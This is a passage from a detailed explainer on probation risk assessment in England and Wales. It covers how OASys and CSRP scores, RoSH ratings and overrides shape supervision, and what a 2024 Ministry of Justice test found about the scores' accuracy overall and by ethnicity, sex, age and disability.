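The score bands and the RoSH levels have the same names but refer to very different probabilities. The very high band of CSRP starts at 6.9%, so most people in it will probably have no proven serious reoffence within two years. A very high RoSH rating means that serious harm is more likely than not to happen soon. CSRP misses harm that never leads to a conviction, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. An officer who applies the definition of very high RoSH literally needs strong evidence about the individual,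 such as a plan to attack a particular person.

### How far to trust a rating, and when to override a score

A rating is reliable if two officers who assess the same person separately reach the same level. HMPPS accepts that assessors may differ, partly because of personal bias and local habits, and describes the line between medium and high as one of the hardest to draw. That line also matters more than most, because a high rating brings more restrictions.

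It is hard to test whether the ratings are valid, meaning whether people with higher ratings cause more serious harm. Much of the harm that officers are trying to prevent never leads to a conviction, including abuse that victims never report. Closer supervision may also prevent the harm that a high rating predicts, as with the Illinois parole tables.

The Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, developed by Canadian researchers, adds up points for 43 items and then lets the assessor override the resulting risk level. In a 2012 study in Ontario, Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo found that these overrides made the instrument worse at predicting reoffending. Accuracy fell more for people convicted of sexual offences, whose risk level assessors raised more often. According to HMPPS guidance for England and Wales, the scores used there predict proven reoffending as accurately for people with domestic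 abuse concerns as for others, and overriding them usually makes the predictions worse.

This evidence counts against overrides based on a general impression that someone is dangerous, but less against those based on a rare and decisive fact. In Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. A credible threat to kill someone is a fact of that kind. Some overrides reflect how serious an offence would be rather than how likely it is, and a study that counts reoffences will record these as errors.

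### Which tier of supervision

In August 2026 the Chief Probation Officer announced a new seven-tier system for setting the level of supervision from 1 October (Thornden-Edwards, 2026, *Implementation of the Sentencing Act 2026 and associated changes to probation practice*). Each tier, from A to G, has a maximum level of supervision and a minimum expectation. In a conference presentation, Barrow and Matthews (2026) said the changes include more frequent reviews and more weight for actuarial scores in choosing the tier.

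The scores alone do not determine a person's tier. According to *Probation reforms*, a briefing by Clinks, a charity that supports voluntary organisations in criminal justice, the officer's RoSH rating is applied on top of the scores so that each person's tier provides enough supervision to manage the risk. The same is done with a person's status under the Multi-Agency Public Protection Arrangements (MAPPA), through which police, prisons and probation jointly manage certain offenders. If the man's officer rated him high, he could see probation staff more often than his scores alone would suggest.

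People with current or past domestic abuse concerns cannot go into the lowest three tiers. This policy in effect overrides the scores, although HMPPS warns individual officers against doing so for this group. The two positions are compatible if the policy is meant to guard against abuse that never reaches a court, since the scores predict only proven reoffending. The policy probably makes the tiers less accurate at predicting convictions.

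The assessment can also determine how long people are supervised after leaving prison. Under the Sentencing Act 2026, active supervision stops for some people in the last third of a standard sentence. Thornden-Edwards lists those who stay under supervision to the end, including MAPPA cases and people whom probation assesses as most likely to reoffend. Two men with the same sentence could therefore stop being supervised months apart because their assessments fall on either side of a threshold. Those without active supervision still have licence conditions, and the service can resume supervision if the risk rises.

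The reforms partly ration officers' time. The government wants to cut probation workloads by 25% by 2027/28, according to Clinks. People in the lower tiers will have fewer routine face-to-face appointments, so officers will have fewer chances to notice if a score is too low.

### Choosing programmes

A score indicates how likely someone is to reoffend but not what would help. HMPPS notes that the instruments cannot identify how a risk factor affects an individual or how to deal with it. Officers rely more on the answers in the OASys assessment, which for this man point to alcohol, temper, work and housing.

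When preparing a pre-sentence report, staff also consult the Effective Proposals Framework, a tool that shortlists suitable interventions. The officer then decides what the offender should do and in what order. Stable housing might come first, because someone who sleeps on a different sofa each week is unlikely to attend a course regularly. An accredited programme on thinking and self-control could follow.

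Courts used to set a maximum number of rehabilitation activity days. For new community and suspended sentences from 1 October 2026, a "Probation Requirement" lets the officer decide the type, timing and intensity of this work, as Thornden-Edwards explains. Officers can also ask to end an order early if there is evidence of progress and further supervision is unnecessary. Attendance alone is weak evidence of progress, and HMPPS warns officers not to assume that finishing a programme has dealt with the problem.

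### When something changes

Six months into his order, the man loses his room and starts drinking heavily again. The police tell his probation officer that neighbours called them about a row between him and his new partner, but they have not charged him.

His officer has to carry out a full review, because HMPPS requires one after any significant change and does not allow a new RoSH level without a formal OASys assessment. A new sentence also counts as a significant change. Suppose the new answers about housing and alcohol raise his CSRP score from 2.4% to 3.1%, which moves him from medium to high. His six months without proven offending made the increase slightly smaller, because the serious violence part of the score falls with each month free of proven offending, up to 36 months.

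A police visit to a person's home adds nothing to their score if it did not lead to a conviction or caution. The probation officer can still take it into account, and should find out what happened, how reliable the report is and whether children live in the home. HMPPS considers such evidence essential because an assessment limited to convictions could miss a pattern of violence against partners.

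The officer still has to decide how to respond to the new percentage. They might see the man more often, refer the family to children's services or take him back to court if he has broken the terms of his order.

### What inspectors found in 2026

Between October 2025 and June 2026, inspectors examined how well every probation region in England and Wales protected the public. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Effective Practice Spotlight* (2026) reports that they reviewed 858 cases (530 community sentences and 328 resettlement cases). Planning was sufficient in 57% of cases, and the work that followed was sufficient in 40%. Fewer than half of the assessments met the required standard.

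These percentages measure the quality of officers' work, not the accuracy of the scores. An assessment can include a correctly calculated CSRP score and still fail because the officer never asked about the children in the house. Poor assessments can also affect the scores, since the extended versions depend on what officers find out about the person's drinking, housing and temper.

In HM Inspectorate of Probation's *National findings* (2026), Chief Inspector Martin Jones concluded that practitioners often lacked the curiosity, analytical thinking or confidence to understand risk. They missed patterns of harmful behaviour and chances to protect children. Jones blamed staff shortages, turnover, sickness, inexperience and rapid policy changes, not frontline staff. Under this pressure, staff relied on completing procedures at the expense of analysis.

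The National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025) reported that probation officers' average workload exceeded their capacity in 10 of the 12 regions in July 2025. It put the expected shortfall in 2026–27 at 3,150 full-time staff, about a fifth of the 15,000 needed to manage sentences. In London, a third of probation officer posts were vacant when HM Inspectorate of Probation announced its inspection there.

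Assessment was already getting worse before 2026. The share of cases with an adequate assessment of the risk of harm had fallen from 60% in 2018/19 to 28%, according to *Probation Service standards have declined, says watchdog*, an account of the audit in the prison newspaper Inside Time. The 2026 result is higher but not directly comparable, because that inspection used questions adapted to public protection. The figures also do not show how much of the decline is due to workload, because staff became less experienced over the same period.

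Inspectors found that managers were inconsistent in their oversight and did not always identify or correct poor work. In October 2025 HMPPS's *Management Oversight Policy Framework* (2026) replaced the separate rules for countersigning OASys assessments.

### AI tools that save time

Some of the AI tools announced since 2025 are meant to reduce this workload. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan for Justice* (2025) includes software that transcribes officers' conversations with people on probation. The software does not estimate anyone's chance of reoffending, but it could affect a risk assessment if it leaves out a threat or attributes a remark to the wrong speaker and the officer copies the mistake into OASys.

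Clinks describes a tool for electronic monitoring, due for a pilot in June 2026, as a way for staff to get quick access to tagging and behavioural information, so it is also different from a risk score. The ministry announced one predictive tool in July 2025, which uses facts such as a prisoner's age and past violence in custody to identify who may become violent in prison. It is not a replacement for the OASys scores, because those predict proven reoffending in the community.

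### The parole dossier

Suppose the man seriously wounds someone several years later and receives an extended sentence. The Parole Board then decides whether to release him before the end of the custodial term. Most prisoners never have a Parole Board hearing, because those with standard sentences are released automatically.

A Parole Board panel receives a dossier with the prisoner's scores, reports from professionals and a plan for managing his risk after release. The legal test, set out in the Parole Board's *Risk Assessment Guidance* (2024), is whether release would cause more than a minimal risk of serious harm to the public. The courts have ruled that this has no time limit, so the panel must consider harm that might happen long after the sentence ends. A low CSRP score is relevant evidence, but it covers only proven reoffending within two years, which is less than the panel must consider.

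Panels start from the scores, which "anchor" their assessment. They then examine what the prisoner did and why, which risk and protective factors are still present, how he talks about his offending and whether his behaviour has changed. The guidance warns them not to rely on one tool alone, and no score leads automatically to release or refusal. The panel's own view of harm affects the decision more directly, because a prisoner will pass the test for release if the panel judges that his risk of serious harm is low and likely to stay low.

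The Parole Board's *Decision-Making Framework* (2025) gives panels a common structure for reaching a decision but does not prescribe the result. The Board's guidance on risk says that actuarial instruments predict reoffending more accurately than discretionary judgement, and that professionals tend to overestimate the risk of rare events. But it describes structured professional judgement as best practice, because actuarial scores rely heavily on the past and leave out individual circumstances. This is reasonable if panels depart from the scores for specific reasons, but the evidence on overrides suggests that their predictions will get worse if they do so freely.

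The new bands could also cause confusion. The board's 2024 guidance still refers to OGRS3 and RSR. A panel member used to RSR might take "high" to mean at least 6.9%, when it now starts at 3%.

### Can a group rate apply to one person?

Lawyers and psychologists sometimes object that a score describes a group and is of little use in deciding about one prisoner. In *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) tried to measure this problem by calculating margins of error for groups and for individuals on two widely used tools, one for violence and one for sexual and violent reoffending.

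They used a standard formula, the Wilson interval, for the uncertainty around a rate p observed in n people. With 95% confidence, the limits are:

[ p + c²/2n ± c√( p(1 − p)/n + c²/4n² ) ] / (1 + c²/n), where c = 1.96

If 60% of the 480 people in the high-risk group of the first section's invented tool had reoffended in the data used to build the tool, the formula would give a fairly precise range of 56% to 64%. Hart and colleagues set n to 1 to get a margin for an individual, which widens the range to 8% to 96%. They concluded that estimates for individuals were too imprecise to be useful.

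R. Karl Hanson and Philip Howard, one of the developers of OVP, replied in *Individual confidence intervals do not inform decision-makers* (2010). A person either reoffends or does not, so a range meant to cover a single outcome will almost always be very wide. If a well-tested tool and a worthless one both gave a figure of 60%, both would have the same 8% to 96% range, so the range cannot be used to judge whether a tool is accurate.

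Hanson and Howard are right about the calculation. A 60% risk can be accurate for a group even though each member either reoffends or does not. Abandoning the scores would not avoid the problem of judging individuals by group outcomes, because an experienced officer's judgement also draws on what happened to similar people in the past.

The objection is partly right, because group rates are uncertain when the groups are small. Of Burgess's 25 Joliet men with the fewest points, 76% violated parole, but the Wilson range for that group is 57% to 89%. A person may also differ from the group in an important way the tool does not record, and two sound tools can give the same man different figures because they compare him with different people. The Parole Board therefore tells panels that an actuarial tool is useful only for prisoners who resemble the population on which researchers developed and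 tested it. For instance, a tool built on patients in secure psychiatric hospitals may not work for people in ordinary prisons.

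## The Ministry of Justice's 2024 accuracy test of the OASys scores

In a large 2024 test of the OASys scores that HMPPS had replaced by March 2026, Craik and colleagues calculated scores for people who were on probation in 2018 and checked the Police National Computer for reoffending over the next two years. Most of the formulas came from data on people who entered the system between 2002 and 2008, so the test also measured how well they still worked on a new, later group. The researchers were not outsiders, as they worked for the Ministry of Justice and included Philip Howard, a developer of several of the scores.

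### Two groups of people

The main group, the "starts", was 81,258 people who began a community sentence or left prison under supervision between July and December 2018. If someone started more than once, the team picked one of the dates at random, because always using the first would have raised the measured reoffending rate and always using the last would have lowered it. About 86% of the starts were men, and 55% had a full OASys assessment.

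The other group, the "caseload", was the 189,097 people under supervision on 30 June 2018. Some had just started, and others had already gone more than a year without a proven reoffence. The starts better reflect how the service used most scores in 2024, because officers make most decisions at the beginning of supervision. The caseload shows whether a score still predicts reoffending months later.

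Craik and colleagues chose 2018 to keep the pandemic out of the results, but they only partly succeeded. The first lockdown began in March 2020, before the two-year follow-up of the starts ended between July and December of that year. Fewer chances to offend and slower courts could have lowered the actual reoffending rates a little.

### What counted as accurate

Craik and colleagues adapted their scale for the C-index, on which "good" starts at 0.714, from a convention in psychology for describing the size of an effect. They acknowledge that a stricter scale is common, on which "acceptable" starts at 0.7 and "good" at 0.8. None of the scores for general or violent reoffending would be "good" on that scale.

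The Ministry of Justice classed miscalibration as small if the ratio of actual to predicted odds of reoffending was at least 1.25, moderate at 1.5, large at 1.75 and very large at 2, with equivalent limits for scores that predicted too much reoffending. For example, if a score predicts that 10% of a group will reoffend, the miscalibration counts as small once the actual rate reaches about 12.2% and very large once it reaches about 18.2%.

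A score also counted as well calibrated if chance could explain the gap between predicted and actual reoffending, however wide. This rule hardly matters for tens of thousands of people, but in a small group a poorly calibrated score can pass because there is too little data to detect the error.

### Did the predicted rates come true?

OGRS3, the score for any reoffending, predicted that 50.3% of the starts would reoffend within two years, and 46.5% did. (The calibration figures cover 77,870 of the 81,258 people, so this rate is slightly higher than the 45.07% for the whole group.) The prediction was too high in every band:

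| OGRS3 score | People | Predicted | Actual | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24% | 17,567 | 14.2% | 13.5% | −0.7 |
| 25–49% | 19,093 | 37.2% | 32.3% | −4.9 |
| 50–74% | 23,041 | 62.5% | 56.2% | −6.3 |
| 75–89% | 14,909 | 81.7% | 78.9% | −2.8 |
| 90–100% | 3,260 | 92.3% | 90.4% | −1.8 |

The overall error was negligible, but in the 50–74% band about 1,440 fewer people reoffended than OGRS3 predicted. An officer who read a score of 62% as a literal probability would have somewhat overestimated the risk, although higher bands did have higher reoffending rates.

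Most of the error was in predictions for people without a full OASys assessment. Among the 43,311 people with one, OGRS3 predicted that 58.4% would reoffend, and 57.4% did. Subtracting them from the total leaves 34,559 people, of whom OGRS3 predicted about 40% would reoffend, but only 33% did. This is probably because staff reserve full assessments for people with more problems. Someone without a full assessment may have a steadier life than someone with one and the same criminal record, and OGRS3 does not measure that difference.

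OVP1, the violence score, predicted that 36.9% of people with a full assessment would commit a violent reoffence, and 36.7% did. Even among people with scores of 60% to 79%, the prediction was less than four percentage points too high (68.8% against an actual rate of 65.1%). An accurate average can still hide errors in opposite directions for different groups, such as men and women.

By contrast, RSR, the score for serious reoffending, underestimated the rate. It predicted 1.76%, but the actual rate was 2.19%, about a quarter higher. This put RSR right on the threshold for a small miscalibration.

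Nearly all of RSR's shortfall came from sexual offences, as the residual for its violence part was only 0.05 points. The two sexual reoffending scores were too low, but they also apply only to men with a history of sexual offending. About 200 of the roughly 330 people with a proven contact sexual reoffence were women or men without such a history, so RSR had assigned almost all of them a zero probability of a sexual offence.

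### What "very high" means

Craik and colleagues divided the RSR results into four bands, with the same boundaries that HMPPS now uses for its successor, CSRP:

| RSR score | People | Predicted | Actual | Serious reoffenders (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 1%) | 33,085 | 0.49% | 0.63% | 210 |
| Medium (1–2.99%) | 31,628 | 1.78% | 2.37% | 750 |
| High (3–6.89%) | 11,397 | 4.24% | 4.89% | 560 |
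| Very high (6.9% and over) | 1,760 | 9.04% | 10.91% | 190 |

About one in nine people in the very high band had a proven serious reoffence within two years, 17 times the rate in the low band. The score separated the groups well, but a panel or officer would be wrong to take "very high" to mean that a person will probably commit a serious reoffence.

The very high band also contained only about 11% of the people who went on to commit a proven serious offence, so a service that concentrated all its efforts on that band would miss most of them. More than half of the serious reoffenders had scores under 3%, because the two lower bands held so many more people.

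### How much the interview adds

To see what the full assessment adds to a criminal record, Craik and colleagues compared static scores with scores that include dynamic factors, among starts who had a full assessment:

| Outcome within two years | Static score | C-index | Score with dynamic factors | C-index | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending | OGRS3 | 0.711 | OGP2 | 0.717 | 0.006 |
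| Violence, broadly defined | OGRS4/V | 0.712 | OVP2 | 0.720 | 0.008 |
| Serious non-sexual violence | SNSV, brief | 0.737 | SNSV, longer | 0.751 | 0.014 |

A gain of 0.006 means that using the interview puts about six more of every 1,000 pairs of people in the right order. For serious violence, the gain is about 14 pairs per 1,000. Craik and colleagues published no margins of error for these gains, and the gain for serious violence is based on fewer than 1,000 reoffenders.

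OVP1, the violence score that officers used in 2024, did worse than the table suggests. It requires an interview, but its C-index was 0.709, slightly below the 0.712 of OGRS4/V, which does not require one and was not in use. The comparison is a little unfair to dynamic factors because OVP1 was built on older data. OVP2 is a better test of what they can add.

Craik and colleagues concluded that scores with dynamic factors were generally better at both ranking and calibration. The ranking results support this, but the calibration results are mixed. OVP2 was much closer to the actual rate of violence than OGRS4/V. For any reoffending, OGRS3 was off by 1.1 points and OGP2 by 1.5. The two versions of SNSV were about equally accurate.

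The gains are small partly because a criminal record already contains much of the same information. As Howard and Dixon point out, a person's past problems help to shape their record. A man who has been drinking heavily for ten years may have several convictions for drunken assaults, so the static score already partly reflects his drinking.

The comparison may also understate how much the questions could improve prediction for people who are rarely asked them. It included only people with a full assessment, who were more alike than the whole population, which makes ranking harder for any score. OGRS3's C-index was higher, at 0.736, among all the starts. A few questions about their lives might improve prediction most for the 34,559 people without a full assessment, whose risk OGRS3 overstated.

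### Why the interview may still matter for planning

The answers also help officers decide how to address a person's problems, a benefit the C-index does not measure. Howard and Dixon say there is stronger evidence that assessing dynamic factors helps services choose suitable treatment than that it improves prediction. Treatment reduces reoffending most when services give it to people at higher risk, aim it at problems that contribute to their offending, and deliver it in a way that suits how they learn. People are also more likely to finish a programme that matches their risk and needs.

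Fairness is another argument against purely static scores. People cannot improve such a score by changing their lives, so they may reasonably see it as a verdict rather than an assessment.

These are good reasons to ask the questions, but not to trust the resulting percentage more. They also depend on whether anyone acts on the answers. If the officer records a drinking problem and no treatment place is available, the interview has used the officer's time for almost no gain in accuracy.

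### Time without reoffending

People are most likely to reoffend soon after they start supervision. In Howard and Dixon's data, 8.5% of people committed a proven violent reoffence in the first four months. Of those still in the study after 20 months with no such reoffence, 3.7% committed one in the next four months.

This can happen even if nobody changes. Suppose 100 people have the same score, but 50 of them have an 80% chance of reoffending each year and the other 50 have a 20% chance. In the first year 50 people reoffend, 40 from the riskier half and ten from the other. Only ten of the 50 who remain are from the riskier half, so in the second year 16 of them (32%) reoffend, down from 50% in the first. Time without an offence is useful evidence about which group someone belongs to, and it may also reflect real change.

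OGRS3 and OVP1 ignore this evidence, whereas OGRS4, OGP2, OVP2 and SNSV use it. The difference became obvious when Craik and colleagues turned to the caseload and looked at any reoffending over the following two years:

| Time already spent offence-free | Actual rate | OGRS3 predicted | OGRS4/G predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 months | 44.0% | 49.3% | 49.0% |
| 3–5 months | 38.0% | 47.0% | 42.7% |
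| 6–11 months | 32.5% | 45.1% | 37.2% |
| 12 months or more | 20.4% | 38.2% | 27.7% |

For people who had gone at least a year without a proven reoffence, OGRS3 predicted almost twice the actual reoffending rate. In the same group, OVP1 predicted that 23.3% would reoffend violently, more than twice the actual 10.9%. OGRS4/G also overpredicted, but by much less.

Counting offence-free time also improved the ranking. Among people in the caseload with a full assessment, the C-index for any reoffending was 0.742 for OGRS3, 0.753 for OGRS4/G and 0.757 for OGP2. OGRS3 and OGRS4/G ranked people equally well among the starts, who had no offence-free time, so the 0.011 difference in the caseload is probably due almost entirely to counting offence-free months, which requires only a date already on the computer. Adding the officer's interview, as OGP2 does, raised the C-index by only another 0.004.

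The service calculated OGRS3 and OVP1 at the start of supervision, so these errors did not affect most decisions in 2024. They would have mattered if officers had used a year-old score to decide whether someone still needed close supervision. The credit for offence-free time also has a weakness, because people who offend without being caught get as much of it as people who have stopped.

### Assessing the same people again

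If dynamic factors change, an assessment from the first week should become less useful as time passes. In their study of repeated OVP1 assessments, Howard and Dixon also measured how large this effect is. The 196,493 supervision cases began with an assessment between October 2004 and March 2008, and the follow-up lasted 27 months on average. (Someone with two separate sentences could count as two cases.)

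| Score used | C-index, any violent reoffending | C-index, homicide and wounding |
|---|---|---|
| OVP1, static points only | 0.705 | 0.731 |
| OVP1, first assessment | 0.718 | 0.737 |
| OVP1, most recent assessment | 0.723 | 0.745 |

The most recent assessment ranked about five more pairs in 1,000 correctly for violence in general, and eight more for homicide and wounding. This small gain increased the advantage of dynamic factors over static ones by a third for all violence and more than doubled it for homicide and wounding.

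Howard and Dixon also examined whether a change in a person's score predicted violent reoffending as strongly as a difference between people's first scores. Each extra point at the first assessment raised the likelihood of violent reoffending at any given moment by 6.2%. Each point added later raised it by 5.8%, and each point lost lowered it by a corresponding amount. An officer can therefore treat a five-point fall as a sign of lower risk, rather than just inconsistency in how the form was filled in.

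Moving from no accommodation problems to the worst possible score was associated with a 30% higher likelihood of violence. The same change in the temper score was associated with a 44% higher likelihood of violence and more than double the likelihood of homicide and wounding.

The study tested reassessment as officers actually practised it. About half of the people who had not yet reoffended or returned to prison had a new assessment within four months, as guidelines recommended, and more than a fifth still had none after a year. More careful reassessment might produce larger gains. But officers may be quicker to reassess people whose lives are visibly changing, in which case reassessing everyone would bring a smaller benefit than these results imply.

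### How supervision distorts the test

Everyone in these studies was under supervision, and the probation service supervises people with higher scores more closely. As with the Illinois parole tables, this can make an accurate score look inaccurate. It can affect how well the score appears to rank people, as well as the gap between predicted and actual reoffending.

Suppose that without supervision 60 of 100 high-scoring people and 30 of 100 low-scoring people would reoffend. The score would then have an AUC of 0.65. If officers use the score to focus on the high-scoring group, and the number who reoffend in that group falls from 60 to 45, the AUC drops to 0.58. The score then appears to overpredict reoffending in the high-scoring group by 15 percentage points, even though it correctly predicted what would have happened without supervision.

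The same problem affects the comparison between static scores and interviews. If an officer learns that a man is homeless and finds him a flat, the man's answer about housing will predict reoffending less well than if the officer had done nothing. The small gains from dynamic factors may therefore understate how much those factors matter, though nobody can tell from these data by how much.

Supervision can also raise the proven reoffending rate among people with high scores, because officers who see someone every week may notice offences that would otherwise go undetected.

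Recall to prison ends some people's follow-up early. Craik and colleagues' rates of actual reoffending make no allowance for early exits, although the C-index does. This could account for some of OGRS3's apparent overprediction. RSR may also underpredict by more than 0.43 points, since about a fifth of people left the test of serious reoffending early. The C-index only partly corrects for this, because officers often recall people who seem to be getting worse, so those who drop out are unlikely to be typical of others with the same score.

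But supervision probably does not explain most of OGRS3's error. OGRS3 overpredicted reoffending most among people without a full assessment, who generally get less supervision. The formula was also derived from data on people sentenced in 2002, many of whom were under supervision, so its predictions already include some of the effect of supervision.

All the scores estimate how often people reoffend under the supervision that was usual when analysts collected the data, not how often they would reoffend without supervision. A low score may partly reflect supervision that worked. If the probation service then withdraws supervision from people with low scores, more of them may reoffend than the scores predict.

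Howard and Dixon recognised that measuring the effect of supervision would ideally require a comparison with unsupervised people. Such a group would be hard to study because no officer would record their housing, drinking or temper. A probation service could instead randomly vary the amount of supervision given to people with similar scores, which would at least show how much difference the extra appointments make.

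### What the analysts recommended

Craik and colleagues proposed a general score that includes dynamic factors and a violence score for people without a full assessment. HMPPS now has both scores. The researchers also proposed that each score give credit for offence-free time, and they called for a separate study of the sexual reoffending scores. The ministry published that study alongside theirs.

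Of these proposals, the ministry's results most strongly support counting offence-free time, because it corrected a large error and required no extra work from officers. Adding dynamic factors to the general score was expected to improve ranking only slightly.

A violence score that needs no interview would have helped with the 45% of starts that had no full assessment. OGRS4/V ranked people well enough for this purpose, with a C-index of 0.742 across all starts, but it predicted that 33.6% would reoffend violently when 28.6% did. Analysts could have corrected most of that error by lowering the starting value in the formula, which reduces every predicted percentage without changing the ranking.

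## Accuracy of the OASys scores by ethnicity, sex, age and disability

OVP1 predicted the overall rate of violence in the 2024 test almost exactly, but it underestimated the rate for women and overestimated it for people aged 18 to 20. Craik and colleagues found these errors when they broke down their results by ethnicity, sex, age, disability and other characteristics.

A positive residual means that a score predicted too little reoffending. Unless stated otherwise, the figures cover a two-year follow-up of the 44,684 people who started supervision in the second half of 2018 and had a full OASys assessment. They do not show how accurate HMPPS's current scores are.

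### Ethnicity: ranking

| C-index | OGRS3, any reoffending | OVP2, violence | SNSV with dynamic factors, serious violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian (1,987 people) | 0.708 | 0.742 | 0.785 |
| Black (2,945) | 0.683 | 0.692 | 0.713 |
| Mixed (1,553) | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.751 |
| White (35,652) | 0.711 | 0.718 | 0.741 |

When one person in a pair reoffended and the other didn't, OGRS3 gave the reoffender the higher score in about 683 of every 1,000 pairs of Black people, compared with 711 of every 1,000 pairs of White people. Supervision based on these scores is therefore slightly more likely among Black people to go to someone who won't reoffend instead of someone who will. The C-index measures only the order of the scores, so this difference doesn't show that Black people's scores are too high.

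The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Among the larger group already under supervision in June 2018, which included 10,598 Black people with a full assessment, OGRS3's C-index was 0.709 for Black people and 0.744 for White people.

A group can have a lower C-index even if every prediction is correct. Suppose half of one group has a 20% chance of reoffending and half has an 80% chance. A score that predicts these chances correctly has an AUC of 0.80. In another group, where the chances are 40% and 60%, an equally correct score has an AUC of only 0.60, because people with similar risks are harder to rank. If Black people's risks are closer together than White people's, some of the gap is due to that difference and not to errors in the score.

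Differences in the spread of risk probably don't fully explain why the scores are less accurate for some ethnic groups. An official 2015 evaluation, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK MoJ crime prediction algorithms raise serious concerns*, allowed for these differences and still found weaker prediction of violence for Black and Mixed people, and of non-violent reoffending for all ethnic minority groups. Uneven policing could also contribute. If the police catch some people mainly because of where they live, proven reoffending depends more on chance, which makes it harder to predict.

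### Ethnicity: predicted and actual rates

| Residual (points) | OGRS3, any reoffending | OVP1, violence | OVP2, violence | SNSV with dynamic factors, serious violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | −0.52 | −1.10 | −0.24 | +0.33 |
| Black | −0.07 | −1.84 | −0.26 | +1.47 |
| Mixed | −0.12 | +0.03 | +0.34 | +1.61 |
| White | −1.29 | −0.06 | −0.53 | +0.06 |

OVP2's average prediction was close to the actual rate of proven violence for all four groups, so a percentage from OVP2 meant much the same for a Black person as for a White person. OVP1, the version officers used, predicted about 18 more violent reoffenders per 1,000 Black people than there were. The ministry's thresholds treat this error as negligible.

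The results for serious violence are very different, with SNSV underpredicting reoffending among Black people and people of mixed ethnicity. It gave Black and White people almost the same average prediction, 2.09% and 2.05%, but the actual rates were 3.56% and 2.11%. For people of mixed ethnicity, it predicted 2.4% and the actual rate was 4.0%. With about 100 Black reoffenders and 60 of mixed ethnicity, chance is unlikely to explain gaps this wide. The group under supervision in June 2018 had smaller gaps in the same direction, at 0.59 percentage points for Black people and 0.74 for people of mixed ethnicity.

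RSR, which covers sexual offences as well as serious violence, also underpredicted reoffending by Black people. It predicted a rate of 2.24%, but the actual rate was 4.38%. Craik and colleagues classed this as a very large miscalibration, the worst category on their scale.

This means that Black men's scores for serious violence were, on average, too low compared with the official records. A Black man could be in a lower risk band than a White man with the same chance of a proven serious offence. He might face fewer restrictions as a result, but the people around him might also have less protection.

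Analysts could remove the error by adding ethnicity to the formula. That would raise the score of every Black person, although more than 96% of them had no proven serious violent reoffence within two years. Adding ethnicity would also be hard to defend if the records are biased.

Dynamic factors improved the ranking for serious violence more for Black people and people of mixed ethnicity than for White people. The longer version of SNSV, which includes these factors, had a higher C-index than the brief version for all three groups, rising from 0.686 to 0.713 for Black people, from 0.696 to 0.751 for people of mixed ethnicity and from 0.733 to 0.741 for White people. The June 2018 group showed the same pattern with smaller gains. Scores for Black people and people of mixed ethnicity may therefore lose the most accuracy when there is no full assessment. Only 53% of Black people who started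 supervision had one, compared with 60% of White people.

### Sex and age

| | People | Actual rate of violence | OVP1 residual | OVP2 residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5,677 | 27.5% | +3.74 | −0.03 |
| Men | 39,007 | 38.0% | −0.80 | −0.37 |
| Age 18–20 | 2,775 | 40.4% | −3.40 | +0.04 |
| Age 21–24 | 5,557 | 39.0% | −3.18 | −1.87 |
| Age 25–29 | 8,611 | 40.5% | +0.19 | −0.41 |
| Age 30–39 | 15,528 | 38.8% | +0.87 | −0.23 |
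| Age 40–49 | 8,117 | 32.4% | +0.57 | −0.45 |
| Age 50–59 | 3,169 | 25.4% | −0.35 | +1.72 |
| Age 60 and over | 926 | 14.7% | −2.76 | +0.84 |

OVP1 predicted about 238 violent reoffenders per 1,000 women, but there were 275, so a woman could miss out on a programme for violent behaviour because her score was just below the required level. It predicted 438 per 1,000 people aged 18 to 20, but there were 404, so some young people probably got more supervision than their risk justified. OVP2 removed both errors, though it was somewhat worse than OVP1 for people in their fifties.

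The errors for serious violence were in the opposite direction. The longer version of SNSV predicted a rate of 1.04% for women, but the actual rate was 0.60%. For people aged 18 to 20, the brief version predicted 3.3%, but the actual rate was 4.6%. OGRS3 was also too high for women, with a residual of −3.75. A woman's scores could therefore understate her risk of violence in general but overstate her risk of serious violence, and a 19-year-old's could do the opposite, so it makes little sense to call OASys scores as a whole too high or too low for either group.

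Among the scores for general reoffending, OGRS3 had the largest error for a single age group. It predicted that 35.8% of people in their fifties would reoffend, but 42.5% did. OGRS4/G, which also uses only static factors, was almost exact for this group (+0.06). The error therefore probably comes from how OGRS3 weighs age and criminal record, not from the lack of an interview.

OGRS3 was better at ranking women by risk of reoffending than men (a C-index of 0.739 against 0.706), and better at ranking older people than younger ones, with the C-index rising from 0.668 at ages 18 to 20 to 0.773 at 60 and over. These differences do not necessarily reflect a flaw in OGRS3. Howard had used simulated reoffending data to show that the spread of women's scores should give them a higher C-index even if the scores were equally correct for both sexes. The C-index is also lower within every age band because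 age can no longer help to separate people who are about the same age.

### Learning disabilities, other disabilities and domestic abuse

OASys screens for learning disabilities and challenges but does not diagnose them. The screen flagged 13,934 people, or 31% of those with a full assessment. Of those flagged, 69% reoffended and 46% did so violently. OVP2 predicted their rate of violence well (−0.45) but ranked them less accurately than people without the flag (0.700 against 0.724). The longer version of SNSV predicted a rate of 2.7% for them, below the actual rate of 3.2%.

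Craik and colleagues suggest that poor ranking in this group might justify giving officers' judgement a larger role in deciding who gets a programme. A gap of 24 pairs in 1,000 is weak support for that, because it does not show that officers would rank these people better. The studies of overrides suggest officers might do worse.

The results on disability in general are hard to use. According to the ministry's tables, 60% of people starting supervision had a disability, but only 32% of those under supervision in June 2018 did. Disabled people reoffended less than others among people starting supervision (43% against 48%) but more in the June group (37% against 31%). Two groups from the same service in the same year should not differ this much, so staff or analysts may have recorded disability differently in the two groups. OVP2's residuals were +0.83 for disabled people and −1.97 for others,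 but these figures deserve little weight until the ministry explains the discrepancy.

For domestic abuse, Craik and colleagues divided people into three groups. "Current" perpetrators had been physically violent to a partner in the offence they were sentenced for. "Former" perpetrators had a history of abuse but no such violence in that offence, so some may still have been abusive in other ways.

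| | People | Actual rate of violence | OVP2 residual | OVP2 C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current perpetrators | 6,486 | 38.5% | +0.70 | 0.691 |
| Former perpetrators | 13,988 | 47.4% | +0.82 | 0.673 |
| No recorded abuse | 24,210 | 29.8% | −1.31 | 0.740 |

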